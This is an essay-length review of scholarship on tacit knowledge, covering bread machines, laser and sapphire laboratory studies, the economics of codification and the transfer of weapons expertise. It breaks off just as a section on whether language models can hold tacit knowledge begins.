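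Collins and Ribeiro call the bread-maker a "social prosthesis". An artificial leg need not do everything a natural one does, because the wearer adjusts the rest of her body to it. Similarly, people in the kitchen make up for what the bread-maker lacks, usually without noticing.

Suppose the flour has been in a damp cupboard. The baker feels that the dough is too wet and works in a little more flour. A machine running a fixed programme makes a poor loaf unless its owner steps in. If the baker's knowledge were inside the machine, we would expect it to adjust too. Nonaka's defenders could answer that the designers captured only the knowledge that matters on an ordinary day, and that they could add a moisture sensor for other days. Each sensor would handle one more kind of problem, provided someone had anticipated it.

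Both sides can agree that the machine let people who could not knead make acceptable bread at home, and that the tasks left to them, such as weighing flour, were ones most adults could already do. They disagree about whether the baker's skill is now in the machine or whether the owners no longer need it. The answer makes no difference to someone who only wants a white loaf, but it matters to anyone who expects the same owner to manage with rye flour or without the machine.

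### Knowledge that works only in combination

Collins's work falls within the interactional view, whose other main source is a 1999 article by Scott Cook and John Seely Brown. Cook and Brown distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge and individual from group knowledge, which gives four kinds. They think each kind lets people do things the others do not. They treat all knowledge as something people use when they act, and they reserve the word "knowing" for the skilled activity itself.

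On this view, the Matsushita engineers succeeded because they combined Tanaka's phrase, the feel of the dough in their own hands, the technical vocabulary of their profession and unspoken habits of working together. Without the phrase they might have missed the twist, but they would not have known what the phrase meant if they had not felt the dough. According to Hadjimichael and Tsoukas, interactional scholars accept that people can sometimes make tacit knowledge explicit, for instance when technology improves or when someone decides to share a secret, but deny that the explicit version can then replace the tacit one for a human doing the task.

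Cattani and colleagues (2013) argued that violin makers pass on their skill best through observation, participation and close contact, and that the skill may disappear if people stop practising it, even when written instructions survive, so that later makers have to reinvent it. This offers some support for the view that instructions work only in combination with something else. However, the same thing could happen if the instructions were merely incomplete, and a historical case can't easily separate the two explanations.

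Tsoukas and others who take the practice view object to treating tacit and explicit knowledge as separate ingredients. Tsoukas calls them "two sides of the same coin". These scholars start from Polanyi's account of attending from one thing to another and add that people learn what to attend from by joining an established practice, such as baking or radiology. A trainee who learns to read X-rays also learns which differences radiologists care about.

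On their account, Tanaka thought back over what she had learned by kneading and drew the engineers' attention to one feature of it, but she did not convert her knowledge into another form. Another phrase would have brought out another feature, perhaps the rhythm or the moment when the baker stopped. Any description would have relied on things she did not mention, so she could never have put all of her knowledge into words. Tsoukas therefore uses the term "articulation", which is always partial, instead of "conversion".

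People usually articulate in this way when something has gone wrong. A lecturer who chose her examples without much thought may begin to think about them only when her class falls oddly silent.

In 2001, Tsoukas and Efi Vladimirou found a similar pattern in the call centre of a Greek telecommunications company. The company had rules for dealing with customers, but its operators had to keep adapting them. An operator would speak differently to a caller who was already angry than to a calm one with the same problem. If the company added a rule that operators should apologise to angry callers first, they would still have to recognise anger and judge how much of an apology was enough, which is Ryle's point about applying rules.

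But "always partial" does not specify how much is left over. The company's rules might get a new operator through 95 calls out of 100 or through hardly any, and Tsoukas would be right either way. This is the practice view's weakest point. Most of the articles behind it are theoretical, and the field research consists mainly of close studies of single workplaces. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas accept that the findings of these studies may not apply elsewhere.

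Hadjimichael and Tsoukas think it is misleading to ask which of the three views is right, and would rather ask what a researcher wants to understand. This is sensible advice about methods, because an interviewer in a call centre and a statistician with data on 200 companies will learn different things. But the views disagree about at least one matter of fact. Scholars who take the conversion view assume that explicit knowledge alone can be enough to carry out a task. If they are right, some people who have only the instructions should succeed, and a researcher could test this by counting how many do. The result might well vary with the task and with what people could already do.

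### The economics of writing things down

Bartholomaei (2005) recounts in *To Know is to Be* that economists long treated knowledge as information, which people could store and send cheaply and which was not used up when someone used it. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that much of what a company can do depends on knowledge its workers carry in themselves. Many economists followed them, and some began to call almost any unwritten knowledge "tacit".

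Cowan and colleagues argued against this habit in a 2000 article, which they described as "the skeptical economist's guide to 'tacit knowledge'". Their main concept is the codebook, a set of codes that a writer uses to record knowledge and a reader uses to interpret it. The codebook for a bread recipe would include bakers' definitions of "knead", "prove" and "70 per cent hydration".

Cowan and colleagues point out that people who work skilfully without a manual may be relying on a "displaced" codebook, one that everyone in the group learned long ago and no longer looks at. An observer may therefore mistake their knowledge for tacit knowledge. Suppose that one baker tells another that a dough is slack and needs a fold. Both may have learned the term and the remedy from the same textbook, which is still in the college library, even though the exchange sounds like instinct to a visitor. Bartholomaei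 adds that an occasional visitor would struggle to recognise such a codebook, partly because the group's jargon hides it.

The typists who cannot say where their keys are fit this description, since a picture of a keyboard is their displaced codebook. But studying the picture will not enable anyone to type 80 words a minute, so the argument can be taken too far. Finding a codebook establishes that a group's knowledge was partly codified, but not how much of what its members can do comes from the book.

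In other cases no codebook exists, but somebody could write one. Cowan and colleagues argue that people leave such knowledge uncodified because recording it would cost more than it would return, so it is a mistake to call it tacit by nature. If the costs or incentives change, people may decide to codify it. The remaining category is knowledge that nobody could articulate at any price. Bartholomaei notes that economists can say very little about this kind, because there is no decision to make about codifying it.

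The basic rule fits on one line. Let n be the number of times people will use the written version, b the benefit each time and F the fixed cost of producing it. Codifying pays if

n × b > F

In an example with invented numbers, a bakery's best baker can tell from a bad loaf what went wrong with the dough. Turning her knowledge into a guide would take interviews, photographs and many spoilt batches, and would cost £12,000. Each time a less experienced baker consulted the guide, the bakery would save £40 in wasted ingredients and supervision, so the guide would pay for itself after 300 uses. If the cost fell to £3,000, because cameras and transcription became cheaper or because an AI system drafted the guide from records of past batches, it would pay for itself after 75 uses.

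| Expected uses | Total benefit at £40 a use | Net gain if the guide costs £12,000 | Net gain if the guide costs £3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (small bakery) | £2,000 | −£10,000 | −£1,000 |
| 200 (large bakery) | £8,000 | −£4,000 | £5,000 |
| 500 (chain of bakeries) | £20,000 | £8,000 | £17,000 |

Only the chain writes the guide at the higher cost, but the large bakery also writes one at the lower cost, although its baker knows exactly what she knew before. Her knowledge has stopped being "tacit" only because somebody found a cheaper way to record it. Steinmueller (2022), in *Economics of knowledge codification*, argues more generally that the boundary between tacit and codified knowledge moves as people keep inventing new ways to codify. In earlier work with Dominique Foray, he warned that the absence of a written version does not prove that one is impossible.

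The £40 benefit matters as much as the cost. Suppose only one reader in four can match the photographs to the dough on the table, and the others gain nothing. The average benefit falls to £10 and the large bakery's total to £2,000, so even a £3,000 guide loses money. The two meanings of "impossible to say" affect different parts of the rule. If no description of the baker's judgement could ever be complete, no amount of spending will produce a complete guide. If a complete description would not help anyone, b is zero however little the guide costs.

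The simple rule also leaves out the harm that codifying can do. A rival may get hold of the guide. If the large bakery expects to lose £6,000 as a result, it would be £1,000 worse off with the cheaper guide than with none. The baker also has a reason to hesitate, because her employer may need her less once the guide exists.

### Replies to the economists

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) object in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* that Cowan and colleagues do not separate know-what, meaning knowledge about the world, from know-how, meaning skill and competence. The guide to bad loaves might provide know-what by stating correctly that a dense crumb often means the dough rose for too short a time. A reader who learns this may still be unable to tell a dense crumb from an ordinary one, or to judge when the next dough has risen enough, so the statement transfers only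 part of the baker's knowledge.

They also argue that most useful knowledge is a mixture of tacit and codified, and that codifying it usually loses some of its character. They reject the assumption, which they see in the article by Cowan and colleagues, that more codification is always progress. They conclude that stretching the definition of what people can codify has little practical value for innovation policy or for managing knowledge in companies.

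Cowan and colleagues could answer most of this by pointing out that if the written version does less for its readers than the baker could do in person, b is smaller, and the rule already allows for that. This is correct, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how much better the staff will bake after reading the guide. A bakery needs to know this to apply the rule, and can't work it out from the cost of writing the guide. A manager who assumes that a guide is useful because it was cheap to write will make bad decisions. The only reliable way to find out is to give the guide to some of the staff and compare their loaves with those of the others.

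Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, attacks the division between tacit and codified knowledge. He uses the philosopher John Searle's work to connect Polanyi's idea with biological accounts of how brain processes, conscious states and acts of speech are related. Searle held that people can understand a sentence only by relying on background abilities that are not themselves sentences. His best-known illustration is the verb "cut". We know that cutting grass and cutting a cake call for different actions. Someone who ran a lawnmower over the cake would have misunderstood, although the dictionary definition of "cut" doesn't rule that out.

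If Searle is right, a guide on a shelf is paper with marks on it, not a second kind of knowledge beside the baker's. The marks can affect what a person does if she has suitable abilities. On this view, codifying knowledge does not move it from one container to another. An economist could accept this and still ask when a guide is worth printing, provided she remembers that the answer depends on who will read it.

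The codebook has the same problem. Kimble describes Paul Duguid's objection to the idea that a message can carry its own instructions for use. Such a message must either contain everything its reader needs or refer the reader to a codebook. But the reader has to know how to use the codebook, and if that takes another codebook, the result is an endless series like Ryle's. In practice the series stops because readers already know a great deal. Cowan and colleagues do not deny this, and according to Bartholomaei they expect readers to have previous knowledge to build on. The two sides differ partly because the economists want to know what a further page of writing would add for competent readers, while their critics want to know what made those readers competent.

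Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007) wrote in *The "codification debate" revisited* that the debate had reached an impasse, and they proposed a more precise definition of tacit knowledge to resolve it.

### Tacitness as a matter of degree

Other researchers treated tacitness as a matter of degree. In 1987 Sidney Winter proposed describing a company's knowledge along several scales, including how far people can articulate it, how easily they can teach it, how complex it is and how much an outsider can learn by watching. He also thought a company could sometimes move its knowledge along a scale, for instance by paying someone to write it down.

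In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, Zander and Kogut (1995) turned scales of this kind into a questionnaire about manufacturing. Codifiability was the extent to which a company could put a process into documents or software. Teachability was how easily new workers could learn the process, and complexity reflected how many different kinds of skill and operation it combined.

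These scales are worth keeping apart because a task can be high on one and low on another. Weighing salt is easy to codify and easy to teach. Kneading by hand is hard to codify, but most beginners can learn it adequately in a few sessions with someone who knows how. Planning deliveries for 40 bakeries is complex, and new planners may need months to learn it, although every rule they use is in a manual. Because the single word "tacit" doesn't distinguish between these scales, someone who hears that kneading is tacit may wrongly infer that it takes years to learn.

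Zander and Kogut found that companies transferred a manufacturing capability to other sites sooner when it was easier to codify and teach. These qualities did not explain how soon competitors imitated it. Imitation depended more on whether knowledge of the process was already common among competitors and whether the company kept improving it. Their data therefore gave little support to the fear that writing things down mainly helps rivals. They warned instead that companies under pressure to expand quickly may settle on ways of working that are easy to codify, then find that these do not suit every market.

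The survey recorded what people in the companies thought about their own processes, and management researchers who have since adapted the measure call it "perceived codifiability". A respondent may think that nobody could write a useful manual because nobody has tried, or that the existing manual is complete because she no longer notices what she adds to it. Zander and Kogut also regard a company as a social community whose members share ways of coding what they know, and they say that new knowledge is difficult to reproduce without such a community. Their result is therefore about documents that pass between colleagues, and a stranger with the same documents might do much worse.

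Some researchers measure tacit knowledge indirectly when they cannot ask about it. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas describe a study of 23 American professional basketball teams from 1980 to 1994 that used the time players had spent together as a measure of the team's shared tacit knowledge. Teams did better as this time increased, up to a point, and then worse. The study's explanation for the decline is that successful teams become inflexible. But players who have been together for many years are also older, which could also explain the decline. The earlier improvement could come from trust or from familiarity with one another's habits, which a new player might learn from a good scouting report.

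The choice of words can matter as much as the choice of measure. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas report a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found that online courses conveyed tacit knowledge as well as classroom teaching did. That would be surprising if people could acquire tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert, but their review counts "procedural knowledge", meaning knowledge of how to carry out a task, as a synonym for tacit knowledge. Some procedural knowledge, such as how to change a printer cartridge, can be written down and taught online.

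## Field studies of laboratories and Collins's three kinds

Questionnaires record what people believe about their own know-how. Since the early 1970s, sociologists of science have also studied know-how by following a technique from laboratory to laboratory to find out who could make it work and who had taught them. The best-known studies are by Harry Collins, who later compared baking with and without a bread machine. He drew on this kind of work to sort tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why nobody has written it down.

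### Building a laser from a paper

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied physicists trying to build a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run one in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

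In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. At each one he asked for the names of others. He then looked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations, but found no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his purpose because he could easily tell whether a laboratory had learned to build one by whether its laser worked.

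Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. Of the 12 transfers he mapped, four involved someone working elsewhere for a long period. One visit was often not enough, and people whose first attempt failed went back or telephoned again. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

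His interviews turned up some ordinary reasons for this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough for others to do it. Some physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. One said that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The British defence laboratory was far enough ahead to help the others freely, but the remaining six saw one another as competitors. Of the 15 possible pairs among those six, eight had not heard of each other's work on the laser, and they still did not get in touch after Collins told them about it.

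In other cases the hosts did not know what their visitors needed. A Canadian physicist saw that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a property that people then thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

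Explicit knowledge sometimes made the work harder. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The missing knowledge was that a rough shape would do, which anyone who knew it could have said in one sentence. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

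Collins left open the possibility that someone could build the laser from publications. Someone might even reinvent it without reading anything, and a British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. He also thought the early articles were meant to do little more than establish priority. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university set out to follow it and began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. Collins published before that attempt was finished, so his study does not include the result of its best test of a detailed document.

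### Measuring how long sapphire rings

In a later study, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a measurement that only one group in the world seemed able to make. The quality factor of a material, or Q, describes how slowly its vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the time t that its vibration takes to shrink to half its size is

t = (ln 2 × Q) / (π × f) ≈ 0.22 × Q / f

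Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting a Q of up to 400 million for sapphire for about 20 years. When a crystal with that Q vibrates 40,000 times a second, the amplitude takes about 37 minutes to fall to half. No Western laboratory had measured a Q above about 50 million, at which the same decay takes less than five minutes. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted to know who was right because they needed a mirror material with a very high Q.

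To measure Q, experimenters hang a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and record how the vibration decays. If energy leaks into the thread or its clamp, the measured Q is too low, and hardly any honest mistake makes it too high. That counted in favour of the Russian figure. But a Western group that got a low reading could not tell whether its technique was at fault or the Russians had better crystals.

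In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried it on 20 different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had watched him work. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after spending 90 hours together in the laboratory in one week, they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

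The Glasgow physicists told Collins that they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a figure after several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. They had been pumping out the chamber for two and a half hours before each run, but he halved this time by accepting a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy.

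Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but as Collins notes, a reader could easily take it for a schematic diagram. The same book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, but did not say how much to use. A Glasgow physicist could judge roughly whether there was enough by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal, but he found it hard to specify the amount. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that it worked with some people's skin and not others', so they recorded in their notebook whose grease was on each thread.

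Collins sorted these lessons with a five-part classification that he had devised before his three kinds:

- Concealed knowledge is what people keep back deliberately or a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience occurs when the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge has to be conveyed by pointing, demonstrating or feeling.
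- Unrecognised knowledge is something that experts do without realising it matters, and that visitors copy without noticing.
- Uncognised knowledge is an ability such as forming sentences in one's own language, which people use without knowing how.

Collins classified the vacuum and the length of the thread as concealed knowledge or mismatched salience, and the care needed with the clamp as ostensive knowledge. The grease had aspects of mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge. He found no uncognised knowledge passing between the two groups, because both already shared the general language of science.

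Most of these lessons are easy to state, and Collins does so, but in 1998 it was hard to pick them out from everything else that might have mattered. Learning how much grease to use seems harder. Photographs labelled "too little", "enough" and "too much" might have helped, but nobody in the study seems to have tried them.

Collins thinks written reports could also give readers some of the patience they need. He proposes that experimenters state how hard a measurement was, for example that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. Someone who had read this would not give up after ten failures. Glasgow succeeded through personal contact, but that was apparently not the only way, since Collins also mentions that an Australian group reported in July 1999 independently replicating the Russian result with tungsten wire.

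### Nuclear design and Stepnogorsk

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and the recollections of weapons designers to apply the idea to a technology that governments had documented for decades. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", which includes knowledge that could be put into words but hasn't been. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented. A later programme would have to partly reinvent them rather than just copy them.

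In a summary of this work for The Independent, they recall that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War, because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated. The story is good evidence that experts can misjudge how much skill a job takes, but weaker evidence about how much documents help, because the wartime staff had no earlier design to copy.

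The designers also told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer codes did not remove the need for judgement. They were in a good position to know, but they also had an interest in saying so, because a laboratory that relies on judgement has to keep its designers. Gusterson (2005) describes how, after nuclear testing ended, the weapons laboratories tried to train new scientists to maintain devices they could not test. Test data from the 1950s and 1960s had survived in filing cabinets, but the new scientists still had to make sense of it.

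Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, cites a case from the Soviet biological weapons programme against the claim that AI removes the need for expertise. Scientists in Russia had designed an anthrax weapon, and the authorities chose a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to produce it. The plant received extensive protocols and samples, yet took five years to achieve production. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian facility came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to the site took three additional years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original.

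The two delays have different causes. The protocols left out things that the visitors knew, so the visitors could fill the gaps. But nobody at either site yet knew how the process would have to change at Stepnogorsk, so the designers could not have written it down or taught it, and the staff had to find it out by experiment. A fuller protocol might have shortened the first delay without shortening the second much.

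Poor management could also have slowed the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on archives and extensive interviews with former American and Soviet scientists. In an article also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that a programme's organisation of work, management and social environment can help or hinder it, and that secrecy makes it harder for knowledge to spread. A secretive programme that kept its designers and producers apart would therefore have struggled even if the missing knowledge was easy to put into words. *Bioweapons proliferation*, a paper on science studies and public policy, goes further and argues that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are insufficient for assessing the threat.

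### What a visit brings

These histories are good evidence that particular documents were not enough for particular people at the time. They also make it likely that the visits helped, but they cannot show which part of a visit helped.

Suppose our baker sends her recipe card to a bakery in another town, where the staff make poor loaves from it for a month. She then spends a week with them and the loaves improve. She may have shown them how to knead, mentioned the lukewarm water, noticed that their flour was damp, or brought her own flour. Or she may only have told them that her first 50 loaves were bad too, so they kept going. In each case the staff failed with the card and succeeded after the visit, but only the kneading lesson involves anything that is hard to put into words.

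To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary the help, for example by giving some bakeries the card and a telephone line to the baker, others the card and a silent demonstration, and others the card alone. None of the field studies did this. The physicists' telephone calls suggest that words alone were sometimes useful. But Collins does not report how far calls would have taken a laboratory that had never sent a visitor, so his study leaves open whether a patient adviser who knew the laser well could have supplied in conversation what was missing.

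Collins takes the two failures with go-betweens as evidence that knowledge cannot be separated from the person who has it. The failures may have a simpler explanation. A go-between who has never built the laser cannot answer a learner's question if the notes do not cover it, even if an experienced builder could answer it briefly.

We also cannot use these histories to estimate how often documents are enough, because of how the cases were chosen. Collins says that his laser study was probably "untypically suitable" for illustrating his argument, since the field was new and the work experimental. Sociologists have little to write about when physicists follow a published method without difficulty.

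Pinch (2013) questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them. Pinch also sees a tension between Collins's treatment of tacit knowledge as real and Collins's own idea of the "experimenters' regress". The regress arises when scientists dispute whether an effect exists. They cannot judge an experiment's competence by whether it gave the right result, as they normally would, because they disagree about what the right result is.

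Some claims that a laboratory lacked tacit knowledge may be open to doubt, because an observer can blame a group's failure to find an effect on lack of skill only after deciding that the effect is real. The laser case largely avoids this problem, because everyone agreed on what a working laser was. In the sapphire case, the Glasgow group believed in the high Q for about a year before measuring one. If the Russians had been wrong, that belief would look gullible. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would have taken the episode with the wrong crystal almost as a disproof.

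### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins set out his three kinds of tacit knowledge in the book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). The following year, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he wrote that all his earlier work on tacit knowledge had conflated the three. He did not have the term in mind when he first wrote about the laser, and changed the subtitle after a referee told him that tacit knowledge was his topic.

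Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell but, for no deep reason, have not told. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realize that a learner needs to hear something. In a passage that Taber (2013) quotes in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, the book describes it as knowledge that "just happens not to have been explicated". Collins thinks people can easily make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. The qualification is sensible, because the baker can answer any question about her card but cannot foresee everything every reader will need to ask.

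Somatic tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's balance, is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. Collins thinks it could still be explained in principle, because scientists could work out what the body is doing. He regards the difficulty as an accident of our physical make-up and gives the example of cycling on the Moon. Gravity is about a sixth as strong there, so a bicycle would take roughly two and a half times as long to topple from the same tilt. The rider would have more time to think about which way to steer, so Polanyi's formula might be more useful.

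Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. One of Collins's examples is judging whether a loaf is good enough, which the bread machine left to its owner. Another comes from martial arts, where you could win a bout by hitting your opponent on the head with a baseball bat, but the community of fighters decides which moves are right and would not accept that one.

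An example in the laser paper helps explain why Collins thinks nobody could write collective knowledge down. A pupil learning algebra has to grasp that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and on Tuesday as on Monday. Yet x may stand for different quantities in two equations, and a capital X may or may not mean something else. Anyone who tried to list these rules would end up listing every use of x so far, and the list still would not settle the next one. Collins says people cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius might one day explain how societies do it.

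| Kind | Why it is tacit | Could people make it explicit, in Collins's view? | Example from the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Someone is keeping it secret, has overlooked it or thinks it obvious | Yes, at least a bit at a time | The water should be lukewarm |
| Somatic | Human bodies and brains work in ways that their owners cannot describe or follow as instructions | Yes in principle, through science | How hard to press as the dough changes |
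| Collective | It belongs to a community and people learn it by taking part | No, as far as anyone can foresee | What this town counts as a good loaf |

Collins stressed in his reply that the three kinds usually occur together. One reviewer, Charles Lowney, had offered a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge, and Collins objected that no craft is an example of a single kind. It therefore makes little sense to ask which kind baking is. A learner needs to know which parts of the work belong to which kind. Collins adds that all three feel the same to someone who lacks them, so she may find this hard to discover. In each case she makes no progress until she spends time with someone who has the knowledge.

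Collins also wrote that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. Writers often cite his study of them, the most famous field study of tacit knowledge, as evidence that some knowledge cannot be written down. But by his later account, much of the builders' knowledge could have been written down if people had been more open or had known what to mention. Readers still mix up the kinds. For example, Taber writes in the abstract of a review that Collins treats the craft knowledge that sometimes delays transfers between laboratories as collective knowledge.

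Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge differently, by who holds it. Her article on AI and biological weapons says that individuals have personal knowledge, teams have communal knowledge that no member fully possesses, and organisations have knowledge in their culture and the way they structure work. Communal knowledge tends to disappear when a team splits up. Collins's collective knowledge is less fragile, because it belongs to a whole society. If our baker's staff all moved to different bakeries in the same town, they would lose their way of working together but would still know what their customers mean by a good loaf.

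### Objections to the three kinds

Taber calls relational knowledge an "interloper" in the scheme. If the baker knows about the lukewarm water but hasn't mentioned it, her knowledge is explicit. Her reader doesn't know about it at all, so on this view neither of them has tacit knowledge. Collins can reply that he is studying how knowledge passes between people. The reader can't learn about the water from the card and has to meet the baker, just as he would to learn how to knead. This is a good reason to study both in the field, but it does not make an unmentioned fact the same sort of thing as a skill.

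Philosophers who otherwise want to build on the scheme have also criticized the definition and the name. "Somatic" and "collective" refer to where knowledge resides, whereas knowledge is relational when only circumstances have kept it unsaid. A single fact can therefore seem to belong in two categories. The town's liking for dark crust is part of its collective standard, but someone could have told a new baker "they like it dark here" on her first day. The philosophers suggest that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should specify for whom and when, which would also answer Taber. The detail about lukewarm water is explicit for the baker now, but unavailable to her reader until he asks.

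Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that people use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge to gain advantage in labour conflicts and to protect their professional independence. A baker who fears for her job has good reason to say that nobody could write down what she does, while an employer who wants to replace her has good reason to disagree. Lynch would rather study such uses than treat tacit knowledge as something that people possess. Similar motives could affect what people say in interviews, which supply most of the evidence in the field studies.

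In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton argues that Collins confuses explaining a process with stating what a practitioner knows. He raised this objection about the robot cyclist, and he traces the confusion to Collins's definition of "explicit". Collins recognises four ways of making something explicit: elaborating on it, transforming it, building a machine that does it and explaining it scientifically. He describes all four in terms of "strings", which are bits of matter with patterns in them, such as print, sound waves or marks on a beach. Thornton objects that strings act on things by ordinary cause and effect. If that is enough to make a process explicit, he finds it hard to see what knowledge could remain tacit.

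The claim that people could make somatic knowledge explicit might mean that a scientist could explain how a baker kneads, that an engineer could build a machine to knead, that the baker could say what she is doing, or that a novice could learn to knead from an explanation. Collins's argument supports only the first two.

Collins had partly answered this two years before Thornton's article. He said that someone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride it, whether or not he knows how he does it, and that philosophers find tacit knowledge puzzling only because they start from a definition rooted in the explicit. He also saw no mystery in knowledge being tacit at one moment and explicit at another. This is a reasonable defence of calling the skill knowledge, but it does not meet Thornton's objection about the robot cyclist. Collins conceded that his position here was "not quite squared-away",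 since he wanted to analyse knowledge as "stuff" that passes between people while also holding that only people can know anything.

Taber doubts that collective knowledge is impossible to put into words. He argues that if people can pick up cues about what is appropriate, somebody could in principle identify those cues and write them down. Collins answers that the knowledge is located in society, which keeps changing, and that individuals draw on it somewhat as parasites do. The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. A long-standing resident could write a page about the town's taste in bread, and a newcomer could bake by it successfully this year, but she would still have to live there to notice when the page had gone out of date.

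## Whether a language model can hold tacit knowledge itself

For decades, programmers had to specify in advance how a computer would do a task, much as engineers had to decide which movements the bread machine would make. But people do many things by rules that nobody can state, so programmers could not write those rules down. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". He used it to explain why computers had taken over so much clerical work, which follows set procedures, but so little cleaning, which depends on adapting to a room, or management, which depends on persuading colleagues.

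### Learning from examples

Autor considered two ways around the paradox and had doubts about both, according to an account of his argument from IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies. One is to control the environment until a simple machine can work in it, as the millers and yeast companies do for the bread machine. Amazon did this for its Kiva robots, which carry shelves around warehouses designed for them. The other is machine learning, in which engineers give a program examples instead of rules.

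Suppose a bakery photographs 10,000 doughs, its best baker marks each one "ready" or "not ready", and programmers use her marks to train a program. The program turns a photograph into an answer using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. At first it only guesses. After each wrong answer, a training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. Eventually the program may sort new photographs about as well as the baker does, although neither she nor the programmers ever stated a rule.

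Engineers train a large language model (LLM) in a similar way, on text. The basic task is to predict the next word. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the word that actually comes next, training reduces the quantity

loss = −ln p

If the text reads "finished dough springs back" and the model gives "back" a probability of 0.1 after the first three words, the loss on that word is about 2.3. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts the loss to about 0.7. As the model trains on a vast amount of text, its weights come to reflect whatever regularities help with prediction, including some that writers follow without being able to state them. For example, English speakers and LLMs both write "a lovely little old oven" rather than "an old little lovely oven", though few speakers could explain why.

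A computer can therefore learn to do a task even though nobody can state the rule, before or after training, so Autor's premise can be true and the conclusion false. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned the board game Go largely from examples and practice, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas mention this win, along with self-driving cars, as a reason to reconsider whether tacit knowledge plays any part in what machines do.

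A program can score well without responding to what the expert responds to. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) retells the case of an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of horses because every horse picture in its training set carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so nobody noticed at first. The bakery's program could go wrong in the same way if the baker had photographed all the ready doughs under the evening lights.

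We often expect experts to have a rationale for their answers. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues that deep neural networks produce know-how in Ryle's sense but, with possible exceptions, not knowledge with a rationale, because people cannot see how the networks reach their answers.

### Davies's definition and Budding's argument

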